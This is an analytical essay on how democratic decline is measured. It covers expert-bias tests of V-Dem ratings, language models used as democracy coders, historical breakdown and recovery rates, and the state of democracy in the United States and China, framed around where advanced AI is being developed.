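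To test how much pessimism could affect ratings, Marquardt and colleagues simulated ratings by different groups of experts, using the questions in the Liberal Democracy Index. Experts as pessimistic about the world as those in the survey would typically lower a rating by 0.03, while an equally optimistic group would raise it by 0.04. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that pessimism plays "a minor role at most".

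The association is small compared with the differences between countries, but not compared with the average decline. The surveyed experts' own ratings on these questions had fallen by only 0.03 on average. If their opinions about the world caused the whole association, experts with neutral opinions would have recorded almost no average decline. The true effect of those opinions is probably smaller, since some experts must have formed their view of the world partly from the country they study. Still, pessimism could explain a good part of the small fall in the world average, though very little of a fall as large as India's.

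The experiment and this comparison both depend on differences between experts, so neither would reveal a problem if all experts had slowly become stricter to the same degree. Experts may become stricter without being pessimistic about the world, because they have come to expect more of a free press. Weitzel and colleagues came closest to testing for rising standards with their predictions from countable facts, but that method cannot show whether experts became stricter or repression became subtler.

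### Evidence from outside V-Dem

Little and Meng also worry that the people who volunteer to rate countries are those most alarmed about democracy. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, by Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, examined this among experts on American democracy. Those who had worked as V-Dem coders, or were vocal on Twitter, were no more pessimistic than the rest. This makes it less likely that V-Dem attracts unusually pessimistic people, at least in the United States, but the whole profession could still have become more pessimistic. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues do not present the comparison as a direct test of the bias hypothesis.

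Language models seem to offer a way to rate countries without the influence of human moods. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, gave two models V-Dem's questions on 54 indicators for 171 countries. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated countries lower than the experts did, by an average of 0.28 points on scales that typically run from 0 to 3 or 4. Meta's Llama-3.1 rated them 0.5 points higher. Both models' ratings were close to the experts' for countries on which the experts agreed with one another, and differed most where the experts disagreed.

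GPT-4o's lower ratings might suggest that V-Dem's experts are too generous, and Llama's higher ratings might suggest that they are too harsh. Neither bias would affect the trend if it were the same every year. Weidmann and colleagues covered only 2023, so their results cannot show whether the experts became stricter over time.

The problem persists with newer models. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated the exercise with three of them and found average correlations of 0.59 to 0.68 with V-Dem's scores. All the models did worse on scores that had changed since the previous year, which matter most for detecting backsliding. V-Dem had published its 2023 scores before these models were trained, so some of the agreement may come from memorization.

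A language model's judgment is also exposed to the common shock, because it learns from text that people wrote. If journalists and scholars have exaggerated democratic decline, a model trained on their work may repeat the exaggeration. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models trained on overlapping texts can share a bias, so agreement among them, or with V-Dem, is not evidence of accuracy. Models can also give harsher ratings than people do. In *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (2025), six models rated press freedom in 180 countries, and even the one closest to the experts' index gave a harsher rating than the index more than 71 percent of the time.

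Language models may be more useful for gathering evidence than for judging it. V-Dem's experts do not record the facts behind their ratings, so nobody can check whether they judged similar events more harshly in 2023 than in 2003. In *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Maerz and Weidmann propose a pilot in which models compile referenced background information for experts to verify and rank.

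V-Dem already compares experts by having them rate short descriptions of invented countries, and these ratings could provide a more direct test. The descriptions don't change, so if the same experts rated one lower than they had years earlier, their standards must have risen.

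## How often democracies break down and how often they recover

Anyone who wants advanced AI to arrive before politics gets worse is assuming that politics will get worse, which the historical record only partly supports. By V-Dem's classification, a little over 2 percent of the world's democracies broke down each year between 2000 and 2018, and breakdown has historically been much more likely in poor or young democracies than in rich, old ones. About half of the democracies that have broken down since 1994 soon became democracies again, though few of those recoveries seem to have lasted.

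### What income and age predict

Treisman (2023), in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, argues that recent backsliding is roughly what history would lead us to expect, because many countries that democratized in the third wave had low incomes and new institutions. An earlier draft, *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), gives the figures in detail. It uses survival models, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. These models estimate a hazard, the probability that a democracy that has survived to the start of a year will break down during that year.

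Treisman ran the models separately on Polity, Freedom House, V-Dem and the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy (LIED), which records whether a country holds competitive elections in which nearly all adults can vote. In the Polity data, which go back to the early 1800s, the hazard of democratic breakdown is about a third lower when income per person is twice as high, and about 8 percent lower for each extra percentage point of economic growth. It is also much lower in countries with long experience of democracy. Excluding foreign occupations, no democracy in the data had failed at an income above about $26,000 per person or after lasting more than 52 years.

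Treisman tested whether poverty and weak states could explain recent breakdowns. He estimated simpler models on data up to 1999, using only income and the state's administrative capacity, and used them to predict how many democracies would fail from 2000 to 2018.

| Measure of democracy | Predicted breakdowns | Actual breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Polity | 22 | 22 |
| Freedom House (loss of "Free" status) | 24 | 22 |
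| LIED | 30 | 31 |
| V-Dem | 19 | 40 |

The first three results fit the argument well, but V-Dem recorded twice as many breakdowns as the model predicted. This could mean that something new is undermining democracies or that V-Dem's experts have become stricter. Treisman closes the gap by adding growth, the age of the democracy, its past breakdowns and its previous year's EDI score to the model, which then predicts 46 breakdowns. But a country whose score has already fallen to just above the threshold for democracy is more likely to drop below it. The larger model therefore uses backsliding to help predict breakdown, so it can't show that low income and the youth of a democracy were enough to cause both.

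Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Why Democracies Survive*, similarly found that richer democracies are more likely to last, using 235 periods of democracy between 1920 and 2019. They left out income from oil and minerals, which can enrich a government without making citizens independent of that government. For an average electoral democracy of the early twenty-first century, the chance of lasting another twenty years is a little over one in three at $1,000 per person, 60 percent at $5,000, 75 percent at $10,000 and 97 percent at $20,000.

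They give Zambia a 52 percent chance of remaining an electoral democracy for twenty years. If the risk is the same every year, that works out at a yearly hazard $h$ of about 3.2 percent, and the risk over ten years is

$$1-(1-h)^{10}=1-0.968^{10}\approx 0.28$$

At a yearly hazard of 3.2 percent, Zambia's democracy would have a 28 percent chance of breaking down within a decade. (Multiplying 3.2 by ten gives 32 percent, which is slightly too high because a democracy that breaks down in year two can't do so again in year five.) If Zambia were as rich as Brazil, Brownlee and Miao estimate that its democracy would have an 87 percent chance of lasting twenty years. The yearly hazard would then be 0.7 percent and the ten-year risk about 7 percent. These calculations assume a constant hazard, but real hazards rise in recessions and tend to fall as a democracy gets older.

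Older democracies may be safer because practice strengthens their institutions. But fragile democracies also tend to fail early and drop out of the sample, so the survivors would look safer even if practice had no effect. The income above which no democracy has fallen has also risen. In 1997 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi wrote that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina in 1975. Turkey has since broken that rule, and the $26,000 in Treisman's draft is Hungary's income in 2018, when V-Dem reclassified it. Wealth has made breakdown rare, but the threshold has had to be raised every decade or two, so being above it gives any particular country little assurance.

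### Does backsliding usually end in breakdown?

Two analyses of V-Dem's scores reach nearly opposite results on how often democracies survive backsliding. Brownlee and Miao found that democracy survived in 22 of the 30 cases of backsliding between 2000 and 2019. Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg, in a January 2025 policy brief for V-Dem, found that democracy broke down in 41 (84 percent) of the 49 episodes since 1994 whose outcome is known.

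Most of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as a breakdown. Brownlee and Miao, like V-Dem, require a fall of at least 0.1 on the EDI before they call something backsliding. But they use LIED to decide whether democracy ended, so a country still counts as a democracy as long as its elections remain competitive. V-Dem's classification depends largely on the EDI itself, with a dividing line at about 0.5. It is therefore difficult for a middling democracy to backslide under V-Dem's rules without also breaking down. For example, a fall from 0.58 to 0.48 would count as both.

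The 84 percent also leaves out 15 episodes that were still under way in countries that remained democracies. If they are included, democracy had broken down in 41 of 64 episodes, or 64 percent. The final figure could range from 64 percent, if none of the 15 ends in breakdown, to 88 percent, if all of them do.

Hungary is one of the countries on which the two counts differ. In *The Danger Is Real* (2022), Yascha Mounk accused Brownlee and Miao of declaring Hungary and the United States survivors too early. Viktor Orbán's defeat in April 2026 supports Brownlee and Miao on Hungary, since they had argued that even leaders who bend the rules struggle to stop rival parties from eventually beating them. But the defeat took sixteen years, and their definition of survival leaves out what Hungarians lost in the meantime.

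Of the 28 democratic breakdowns Brownlee and Miao counted, 20 happened without a preceding period of backsliding, and more than half of those 20 were takeovers by the executive. A stable score is therefore not a reliable sign that a democracy is safe.

### The resilience argument and what it leaves out

In 2015, Levitsky and Way denied that there was a democratic recession. In *The Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* (2024), they go further and argue that democracy has held up surprisingly well in conditions that should have damaged it badly. China and Russia had become more powerful, Western governments had lost interest in promoting democracy, and the financial crisis had discredited many of them at home. Yet by V-Dem's count, half of the world's regimes were democracies in 2022, compared with 22 percent in 1973.

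Levitsky and Way offer two explanations. One is economic development, which creates businesses, associations and professions that don't depend on the state, so no leader can easily control them all. The number of high-income countries that don't rely on oil rose from 25 to 53 after 1987, and in 2022 Freedom House rated all of them Free except Hungary and Singapore.

Their other explanation is that democracy in poorer countries often survives because would-be autocrats are weak. A government that can't pay its officials or keep its party together can't rig elections effectively. In Ukraine, Viktor Yanukovych fell in 2014 after the security forces abandoned him. Four years later his successor, Petro Poroshenko, tried to declare martial law, apparently to delay an election, and met resistance even from his allies. The election went ahead and he lost badly. This kind of resilience is less reassuring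 than the first, because it depends on rulers remaining incompetent or short of loyal subordinates.

Critics accept much of this but object to the choice of outcome. Kaufman (2025) points out that studies of survival leave out the much larger number of backsliding episodes that stop short of a return to autocracy. *The Value of Tyrannophobia*, a reply to Brownlee and Miao, treats the erosion of democracy, rather than its death, as the main concern. Brownlee and Miao's rejoinder, *A Quiet Consensus* (2022), notes that their critics generally agree with them about wealthy democracies, and warns against spending scarce time and money on "chasing authoritarian ghosts" while poorer democracies are in real danger.

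Wealth seems to protect democracies much less against erosion than against breakdown. Dean (2024) describes a Cornell-led study of nearly 40 countries where democracy has declined since 1990. Half of them, including most of those with severe backsliding, were above the income at which scholars had thought democracies were safe. Inequality may also matter for erosion, even though Treisman found no link between it and breakdown. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes 2024) found that inequality predicts erosion, including in rich, old democracies. Treisman considers an American breakdown extremely unlikely but further erosion quite plausible, according to Stanford FSI's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*.

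Survival rates are the right evidence for judging whether voters will still be able to remove a government in ten years, but they are very weak evidence about what that government could do to its critics before the next election.

### How many declines turn around

Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, tried to count recoveries systematically. They looked for U-turns, episodes in which a decline leads into a recovery, using rules that anyone can apply to the EDI:

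1. The score falls by at least 0.1.
2. A rise of at least 0.1 begins no more than five years after the decline ends.
3. If the final score is within 0.1 of where it started, the recovery is U-shaped. If it ends higher than that, the recovery is J-shaped, and if lower, L-shaped.

An earlier version of *When autocratization is reversed* (2025) found that 98 of the 204 autocratizations that ended between 1900 and 2022 (48 percent) were reversed. Since the mid-1990s, the share has been 70 percent (32 of 46). The published version has slightly higher figures of 52 percent overall and 73 percent for the last 30 years.

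The recent figure is probably too high, though, because recoveries are counted sooner than failures. A decline counts as over as soon as the country's score rises by 0.03 in a year, but if the country settles into stable autocracy, the decline counts as ongoing until five years have passed without change. Forty declines were still under way in 2022, and if none of them reversed, the recent share would fall from 70 to 37 percent.

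Nord and her co-authors chose the five-year limit because most countries hold an election within that time, and they admit that it is arbitrary. It produces odd results in Argentina. The military dictatorship that began in 1966 counts as part of a U-turn because five years passed between the end of the decline and the start of the recovery. The dictatorship that began in 1976 lasted about as long but doesn't count, because the gap was six years.

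About 93 percent of the turnarounds in the 2024 paper restored or improved the earlier level of democracy. "Restored" overstates some of these recoveries, since a country that lost 0.19 and regained only 0.10 would qualify. Many of the countries also had little democracy to restore. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) points out that 36 of the 68 U-shaped recoveries were in countries that were not democracies at either the start or the end.

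Their main objection is that recoveries don't last. They checked whether each country that had returned to democracy then kept its score for five years, allowing a fall of up to 0.05. Before 1994, 82 percent passed. Since then only Mali and Malawi have, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. Two successes is very few, even allowing for two problems with the test. The earlier group's success rate is raised by countries such as the Netherlands, where democracy ended because Germany invaded and returned when the Germans left. The test is also strict, since a fall of 0.05 is only half of what V-Dem requires before it calls something a decline.

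*Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) also finds a low rate of recovery, but for a different reason. It studies only countries where elected governments eroded democracy gradually, so it excludes coups after which soldiers soon held elections. V-Dem's rules can count those cases as U-turns.

| Counted by | Starting group | Test of recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues | Autocratizations that ended, 1900–2022 | Score rises by 0.1, starting within five years | 48% |
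| Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues | The same, since the mid-1990s | The same | 70% |
| V-Dem policy brief | Democracies that broke down, since 1994 | Became a democracy again in a U-turn | 54% |
| Somer and McCoy | Countries with gradual backsliding, since 1990 | Reversed the decline | 4 of 25 |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Returns to democracy, since 1994 | Score held for five years | 2 of 16 (5 more were too recent to judge) |

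Democracies appear much more likely to recover when the reversal starts early. According to the V-Dem brief, successful reversals began on average within four to six years of the start of the decline, or about one electoral term. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down had returned to its earlier level after a decline lasting more than ten years. This doesn't prove that acting early causes success, because some quick recoveries may have happened under weak autocrats who would have fallen soon anyway.

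Hungary will be a good test of the ten-year pattern. The historian Stefano Bottoni told ECPS, a research centre on populism, that the task there may in some respects be harder than the transition of 1989–1990. He calls it "inventing a new democracy" rather than restoring an old one.

### Poland, Brazil and Zambia

These three countries all appear in the literature as successes, and voters removed the government responsible in each. What happened next was quite different.

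In Poland, the Law and Justice party (PiS) took control of public broadcasting within months of winning power in 2015. It also refused to recognise judges the previous government had appointed to the Constitutional Tribunal, and replaced them with its own. The opposition won the 2023 election, while Poland was still a democracy by V-Dem's measure. But PiS's appointees stayed, and the Tribunal and President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, obstructed the new government's reforms. In June 2025 another PiS-backed candidate, Karol Nawrocki, won the presidency. As Bianchi and colleagues describe, a government that follows every rule may never get rid of such holdovers, but breaking the rules to remove them weakens the law it wants to restore.

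Brazil had less damage to repair. Jair Bolsonaro put generals in charge of some of the main ministries and gave hundreds of officers senior posts, but he lost the 2022 election after one term. By the end of 2025, V-Dem rated Brazil an electoral democracy that might qualify as a liberal one. Bianchi and colleagues are more pessimistic because many Brazilians still believe Bolsonaro's false claim that the election was rigged, and they think a coalition including his allies could return to power. That is a reasonable worry about the future, but it doesn't show that the recovery has failed.

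Democracy in Zambia broke down and later recovered. Michael Sata's government began restricting assembly and speech after 2011, and the decline continued under Edgar Lungu until Hakainde Hichilema unexpectedly beat him in 2021. Hichilema, whom Lungu's government had jailed on treason charges, soon decriminalised criticism of the president. Then reform stalled as the economy struggled. His government obstructed opposition parties and passed a cybercrime law so intrusive that the US embassy warned Americans in the country about it. At the end of 2025, V-Dem again classified Zambia as an electoral autocracy, though close to the line between autocracy and democracy. *Democracy Report 2026* cites Zambia as an example of how fragile U-turns can be.

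The same report counts 18 democratizing countries in 2025. Ten of them, including all three that joined the list that year, are in U-turns, meaning they are trying to recover from a recent decline in democracy. Twenty of the 44 autocratizing countries show the reverse pattern, which V-Dem calls a bell-turn, where a country becomes more democratic and then declines. Many countries seem to be moving back and forth rather than steadily becoming more autocratic or more democratic.

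### Three reversals compared

| | Interwar years | 1960s and 1970s | Present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate dates | 1922–1942 | 1960–1975 | Since 1994, 2006 or 2012, depending on the definition |
| Democracies that broke down | Nearly two-thirds | Over a third | 28 breakdowns in 122 countries, 2000–2019 |
| Change in number of democracies | 29 to 12 | 36 to 30 | 95 to 87 since 2016 |
| Typical method | Takeovers, coups and foreign conquest | Military coups | Gradual takeover by elected leaders |

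The figures come from different datasets, mainly Huntington's for the two earlier periods, LIED for recent breakdowns and V-Dem for the recent number of democracies, but they are good enough to show that the present reversal has so far been much shallower than the interwar one. Brownlee and Miao estimate that the interwar period raised a democracy's yearly risk of breakdown by about two percentage points. Since 2000, the yearly risk of a coup has fallen by 0.9 points and the risk of an executive takeover has risen by 0.6, so democracies have become slightly safer from complete breakdown.

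V-Dem's claim that the current wave is worse than that of the 1930s is based on the fact that democracy is declining in more countries at once than ever before, and has been for longer. But there are far more countries now, and many of today's declines are small or in autocracies. The current wave has lasted about as long as that of the 1960s and 1970s if it began in 2012, and longer if it began on either of the other two starting dates.

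The autocracies left by the earlier waves also differed in how long they lasted. Only 42 percent of the autocratizations that ended between 1900 and the mid-1990s gave way to democratization within five years. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues suggest that the Cold War made recovery harder in the second wave, because the superpowers supported friendly dictators. Augusto Pinochet in Chile and Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines both held power for well over a decade.

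Particular events ended both earlier reversals. The Allied victory ended the first, and the second was followed by the Portuguese revolution and the Soviet collapse, which few people foresaw. Two cases are enough to show that democracy can recover from large losses, but not to predict when the present decline will end or whether it will get worse first.

### Forecasts for the next ten years

The forecasts that researchers have tested mostly cover individual countries over a year or two. Treisman describes one by Morgan and colleagues, who trained machine-learning models on about 450 variables to predict which countries would drop to a lower V-Dem category in 2019–2020. Seven electoral democracies became autocracies, and the models' list of the 20 at highest risk included three of them. The list from Treisman's own simpler model included four. There were roughly 50 electoral democracies at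 the time, so a random list of 20 would have included about three of the seven. The models did better on liberal democracies, where one list included three of the four that lost that status and the other included all four, but four cases is a very small sample.

Over longer periods, the models distinguish safe democracies from vulnerable ones fairly well. When Treisman used only income and state capacity to rank countries from 2000 to 2018, a democracy that broke down had a higher predicted risk than one that didn't about 76 to 82 percent of the time. Much of that success comes from easy comparisons, such as Sweden with Mali. The models are less useful for judging whether one middle-income democracy will break down as another did.

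Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues come closer to a global forecast. They calculate that around 28 of the 40 declines under way in 2022 could reverse if the 70 percent rate continued. Their estimate has the same problem as that rate, and many of the 40 declines had already lasted longer than reversed declines typically do, so 28 looks optimistic.

A rough projection from breakdown rates is less dramatic than either camp's rhetoric. V-Dem counts 40 breakdowns in 19 years, or about two a year. At that rate, about 20 of today's 87 democracies would break down over the next decade. If about half of those recovered quickly, as has happened since 1994, the net loss would be around ten, before counting any autocracies that became democracies for the first time or returned to democracy after a longer gap. If the country average for liberal democracy kept falling at its average rate since 2012, it would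 drop by another 0.03 by 2035. Both calculations assume that the recent past is typical, and neither accounts for the effect one large country could have on the population-weighted average.

These models also assume that the causes of breakdown stay roughly the same. Income protects democracy in them because wealth has so far spread power among many people, and autocracy has often failed in weak states because rulers needed help they couldn't rely on. Longer-term forecasters, such as the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who is pessimistic about democracy over the next thousand years, question these assumptions. Data on past breakdowns can't settle whether the assumptions will hold.

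## The state of democracy in the United States and China

A world average of democracy scores is a poor guide to the conditions in which advanced AI is likely to appear first, because nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese. The most capable systems come from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. Their closest rivals are Chinese. If American democracy had disappeared completely in 2025, V-Dem's country average would have dropped by only about 0.004.

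The American and Chinese governments can regulate the AI developers on their territory, buy their systems for the police and the army, restrict exports or take over a laboratory. No other government, however democratic, has comparable power over these companies. The world's average democracy score matters more if AI spreads quickly, since governments everywhere could then use it. Even in the United States and China, a democracy score is only a rough guide, because the companies' owners and managers make many of the decisions.

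The main ratings all show American democracy declining, but by widely different amounts. China's scores are so low that they can hardly fall further.

### V-Dem's account of the American decline

The American LDI fell from 0.85 to 0.73 during Donald Trump's first term and had recovered to 0.79 by 2023. It slipped to 0.75 in 2024 and fell to 0.57 in 2025, a loss of 24 percent in one year. The country's rank dropped from 20th to 51st of 179. Nord and colleagues describe this as the largest one-year fall in American data going back to 1789. By their comparison, a fall of this size took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary, and about a decade under both Narendra Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey. The United States also lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over fifty years.

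| Part of the LDI | Before | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0.86 (2024) | 0.61 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 (2023) | 0.73 |
| Equality before the law and individual liberty | 0.94 (2023) | 0.82 |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | 0.90 (2024) | 0.84 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 (2024) | 0.91 |
| Clean elections | – | not rescored |

The score for legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest in over a century. Nord and colleagues describe this as a loss of a third, but it is 29 percent. Experts also lowered their rating of Congress's oversight of the executive from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 4. In V-Dem's terms, Congress is now unlikely to question or investigate illegal or unethical conduct by the administration.

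The US score for legislative constraints on the executive fell most steeply, but the loss of freedom of expression probably lowered the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) more. V-Dem's formula gives an LDI of about 0.58 from the 2025 scores, close to the published figure. With the other scores at their 2025 levels, the LDI would have been about 0.63 if legislative constraints had stayed at 0.86, or about 0.67 if the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) had stayed at its 2024 level of 0.84. The EDI fell to 0.74, mainly because experts rated the media as less free.

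V-Dem rescores elections only in national election years, so the election scores still describe the vote of November 2024, which Nord and colleagues consider free and fair. The scores are not evidence that electoral conditions held up during 2025. That year, the Justice Department asked nearly every state for voter records, and it later sued 24 that refused. In a V-Dem Institute news release (2026), Staffan Lindberg called the 2026 midterm elections a "critical test" and warned that the country's score would fall further if its election indicators also declined.

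### Freedom House and the expert surveys

Freedom House records a slower decline. It gave the United States 93 points out of 100 for 2005 and 81 for 2025. The 2025 score is the lowest since Freedom House began publishing scores on this scale in 2002, though it still rates the country Free. The United States lost only three of those twelve points in 2025 and the other nine in earlier years, under presidents of both parties. Freedom House attributes the latest drop to gridlock in Congress, unilateral action by the president, reprisals for nonviolent speech and weaker safeguards against corruption.

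In November 2026, Freedom House launched the *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), a quarterly assessment of eight areas. For July to mid-October, it classed government accountability and media freedom as matters of "serious concern", its worst category, and elections as "under pressure", one step better. International IDEA's ratings also put American democracy at its lowest level in the 50 years they cover, according to NPR's *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds* (Schmitz, 2026).

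More frequent evidence comes from Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that has surveyed academics and the public since 2017. It asks them to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) gives these averages for the academics:

| Survey | Experts' rating |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 67 |
| February 2025 | 55 |
| April 2025 | 53 |
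| September 2025 | 54 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 58 |
| February–March 2026 | 57 |
| July 2026 | 60 |

The July rating was the highest of Trump's second term, but still lower than any under Joe Biden. It is close to the experts' recent ratings of Poland (63) and Mexico (60), and far below those of the United Kingdom (83) and Canada (88). Of the experts, 55 percent described the political system as having free and fair elections but only moderate checks on power, and 41 percent described it as having unfair elections and weak checks. Hardly any thought the checks were strong. Bright Line Watch (2026) surveyed another 492 political scientists in October and again reported a partial rebound.

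The public's average rating was 52 in July, much the same as in the spring, but Republicans' ratings fell from 64 to 59 while Democrats' rose from 45 to 50. People also seem to revise their memories. Democrats now rate American democracy in 2020 at 60, although they rated it at 52 at the time.

That is a reason for caution about another finding. UCLA Law's *Legal Experts Say Rule of Law Has Hit Its Lowest Point* (2026) reports that federal judges, lawyers and law professors surveyed in early 2026 put the rule of law at its lowest in at least a decade. It was the first joint survey of these groups, so the comparison with earlier years presumably relies on what they remember.

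### The sceptics' case

The ratings disagree so much about the size of the decline that at least one of them must be misleading. As a share of its scale, V-Dem's LDI fell six times as far in 2025 as Freedom House's score, partly because Freedom House counts many rights that barely changed. But the LDI's fall was also about twice as large as the one in Bright Line Watch's surveys, where the experts' rating fell nine points between November 2024 and the turn of 2026.

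V-Dem's comparison with 1965 is also open to doubt. The 2025 score matches the one for that year, when Congress passed the Voting Rights Act, which was low because southern states were still keeping many Black citizens from the polls. Nord and colleagues stress that the present faults are different, mainly an overreaching executive and pressure on critics. Because the faults differ, the matching scores are weak evidence of how the two periods compare, and the change since 2023 is more informative.

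Some of the evidence in V-Dem's chapter is also weak. It cites a tracker that counts 2,651 "actions and statements" by Trump and his administration, so a hostile remark can count as much as a dismissal. Its examples of pressure on the media include Jeff Bezos's decision that *The Washington Post* would not endorse Kamala Harris, but Bezos owns the paper and made that decision before Trump took office. It is unknown how much such episodes influenced the experts' scores.

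The experts' mood could also affect their ratings. American democracy lost fourteen points in Bright Line Watch's surveys, twelve of them by February 2025, within weeks of Trump's inauguration. The sudden drop suggests that some experts were rating what they feared would happen. In the autumn of 2025, Brendan Nyhan, who co-directs the group, saw no sign of a recovery and called the experts' projections "really pessimistic", according to Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025). Ratings then rose by six points in ten months. Bright Line Watch now adjusts its experts' forecasts for their "record of excess pessimism".

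However, experts whose forecasts are too pessimistic can still judge past events accurately. They also had many events to rate in the first weeks of Trump's second term, including pardons for about 1,500 people convicted over the attack on the Capitol. And experts who simply disliked Trump would have had no reason to raise their ratings while he was still in office. By July 2026, the experts rated American democracy about as highly as Republicans did and ten points higher than Democrats did. Among the experts, 81 percent regarded elections as free from pervasive fraud, compared with 25 percent of Republicans.

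Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found that experts who had worked for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than other experts, though one of the researchers, John Carey, co-directs Bright Line Watch. Marquardt and colleagues estimated that pessimism about the world would typically lower a rating by 0.03, a sixth of the fall in the American rating in 2025. Alarm about Trump in particular could have a stronger effect, but their study did not test this.

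The four V-Dem principal investigators who criticised the report's "inflated language" about the global decline do not extend that criticism to the American score. They call its fall "the big story" of the year and blame it mainly on the loss of media freedom and Congress's failure to hold the executive to account. The direction of the American change therefore seems well established. Its size is much less certain, and V-Dem's figure is the highest of the available estimates.

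### What Congress, the courts and the midterms showed

In 2025 Trump signed 225 executive orders, while the Republican Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters. The administration cancelled or redirected money that Congress had assigned, although the Constitution gives Congress the power over spending. It also dismissed independent inspectors at at least 17 agencies. Nord and colleagues conclude that Congress "abdicated" its role.

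A sceptic could answer that a party in Congress often scrutinises its own president less. Congress kept its legal powers to investigate, withhold money and reject nominees, but its majority chose not to use them. Because V-Dem's score reflects how legislators behave, it can fall quickly when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and rise again when control is divided. The damage is therefore easier to reverse than if Congress had lost those powers, but a president can still do a great deal of harm in two years without oversight.

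The courts resisted more, which is probably why judicial constraints fell only to 0.84. Nord and colleagues report that opponents had brought over 600 lawsuits against the administration. Four federal judges ruled against orders punishing law firms that had represented Trump's opponents, and courts blocked much of an order requiring voters to prove their citizenship when registering. In early 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against some of Trump's tariffs. He attacked the justices and then imposed a new 10 percent tariff under another law. Nord and colleagues regard this as circumventing the court, but by turning to another law, Trump at least accepted that he needed a legal basis. More seriously, they also report that the administration refused to obey some court orders.

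The Supreme Court gave the president more power in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which struck down legal protections against firing the heads of independent agencies. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, it limited the creation of electoral districts in which ethnic minorities form the majority. At least three-quarters of Bright Line Watch's experts consider these decisions a threat to democracy.

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In *Democrats win the US House and Senate*, Colvin, Jalonick and Weissert (2026) of the Associated Press called the result a decisive rebuke of Republican government. Early counts gave Democrats at least 220 of the 435 House seats and 53 of the 100 Senate seats, including two independents. They won Senate seats in Texas for the first time since 1988 and in Kansas for the first time since 1932, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate,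 Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026).

Trump at first accepted the midterm results, but six days after the vote he alleged fraud without identifying the voting machines he questioned or offering specific evidence (AFP, *Trump revives election fraud claims after crushing midterm defeat*, 2026). Few in his party seem to have followed him. Most Republicans were not disputing the results, unlike after earlier elections, according to *The midterm rout could be the end of GOP election fraud claims* (Klawans, 2026). In Arizona, long a centre of such theories, a Republican county official told colleagues the day after the vote that election denial had to stop (News From The States, *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results*, 2026).

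Republicans and Democrats now have similar levels of trust in elections, mainly because Democrats have lost confidence. In July, 55 percent of Republicans and 58 percent of Democrats told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they expected a fair and accurate vote, compared with 46 and 81 percent before the 2022 midterms.

The midterms are strong evidence that American voters can still defeat the governing party in a national election. They are also evidence against the view of the 41 percent of experts who had called elections unfair, although a large enough lead can overcome an unfair system, as in Hungary. Several states had redrawn their districts mid-decade to help one party, and only 4 percent of the experts thought district boundaries favoured neither side. The result provides much less evidence about the media or the civil service, where V-Dem also recorded losses.

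The change in control of Congress will take time to show up in the ratings. V-Dem will reassess elections in its scores for 2026, but Republicans ran Congress for all of that year, so any recovery in legislative constraints should appear only in the scores for 2027. The new majorities can then hold hearings, block spending and, in the Senate, reject nominees. They are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and Trump remains president until January 2029. Bright Line Watch's experts think a lot depends on who follows him. In July they expected a rating of 49 in 2032 if a Republican with Trump's endorsement wins the presidency, 67 if another Republican does and 72 if a Democrat does.

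### China, and what decline means near zero

V-Dem gives China a Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) score of 0.04, ranking it 171st of 179 countries, and an Electoral Democracy Index score of 0.07, ranking it 175th. Freedom House gives it 9 points out of 100, below Russia with 12 and Iran with 10. China has been a closed autocracy throughout the debate over a democratic recession, and its LDI has not changed significantly since 2015.

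Scores this low can stay flat even when conditions for people in China change. Freedom House left the country's score at 9 in 2025 even though officials cracked down on small but increasingly frequent protests. A country that already scores 0.04 on an index from 0 to 1 has almost no room to fall. A country that starts with an EDI of 0.07 cannot meet V-Dem's test for autocratization, which is a fall of more than 0.1.

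Percentages, by contrast, exaggerate small changes in a score as low as China's. A drop from 0.05 to 0.04 would be a 20 percent loss, nearly as large as the American loss in 2025, but within V-Dem's ordinary margin of error for China.

In China, which is already an autocracy, decline means that rule becomes harsher or more personal. In 2018, for example, China abolished presidential term limits under Xi Jinping. This removed a rule that had obliged leaders to hand over the office, though citizens lost no vote because they had never chosen their president. Such a change can have little effect on a country's democracy index score, but it may matter a great deal to anyone worried about one person controlling a powerful technology.

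Some of the losses under Chinese rule also appear in V-Dem's separate rating for Hong Kong, which is 0.14. V-Dem lists the territory among the places still autocratizing. Hong Kong had more freedom to lose than the mainland, so its decline is easier to measure.

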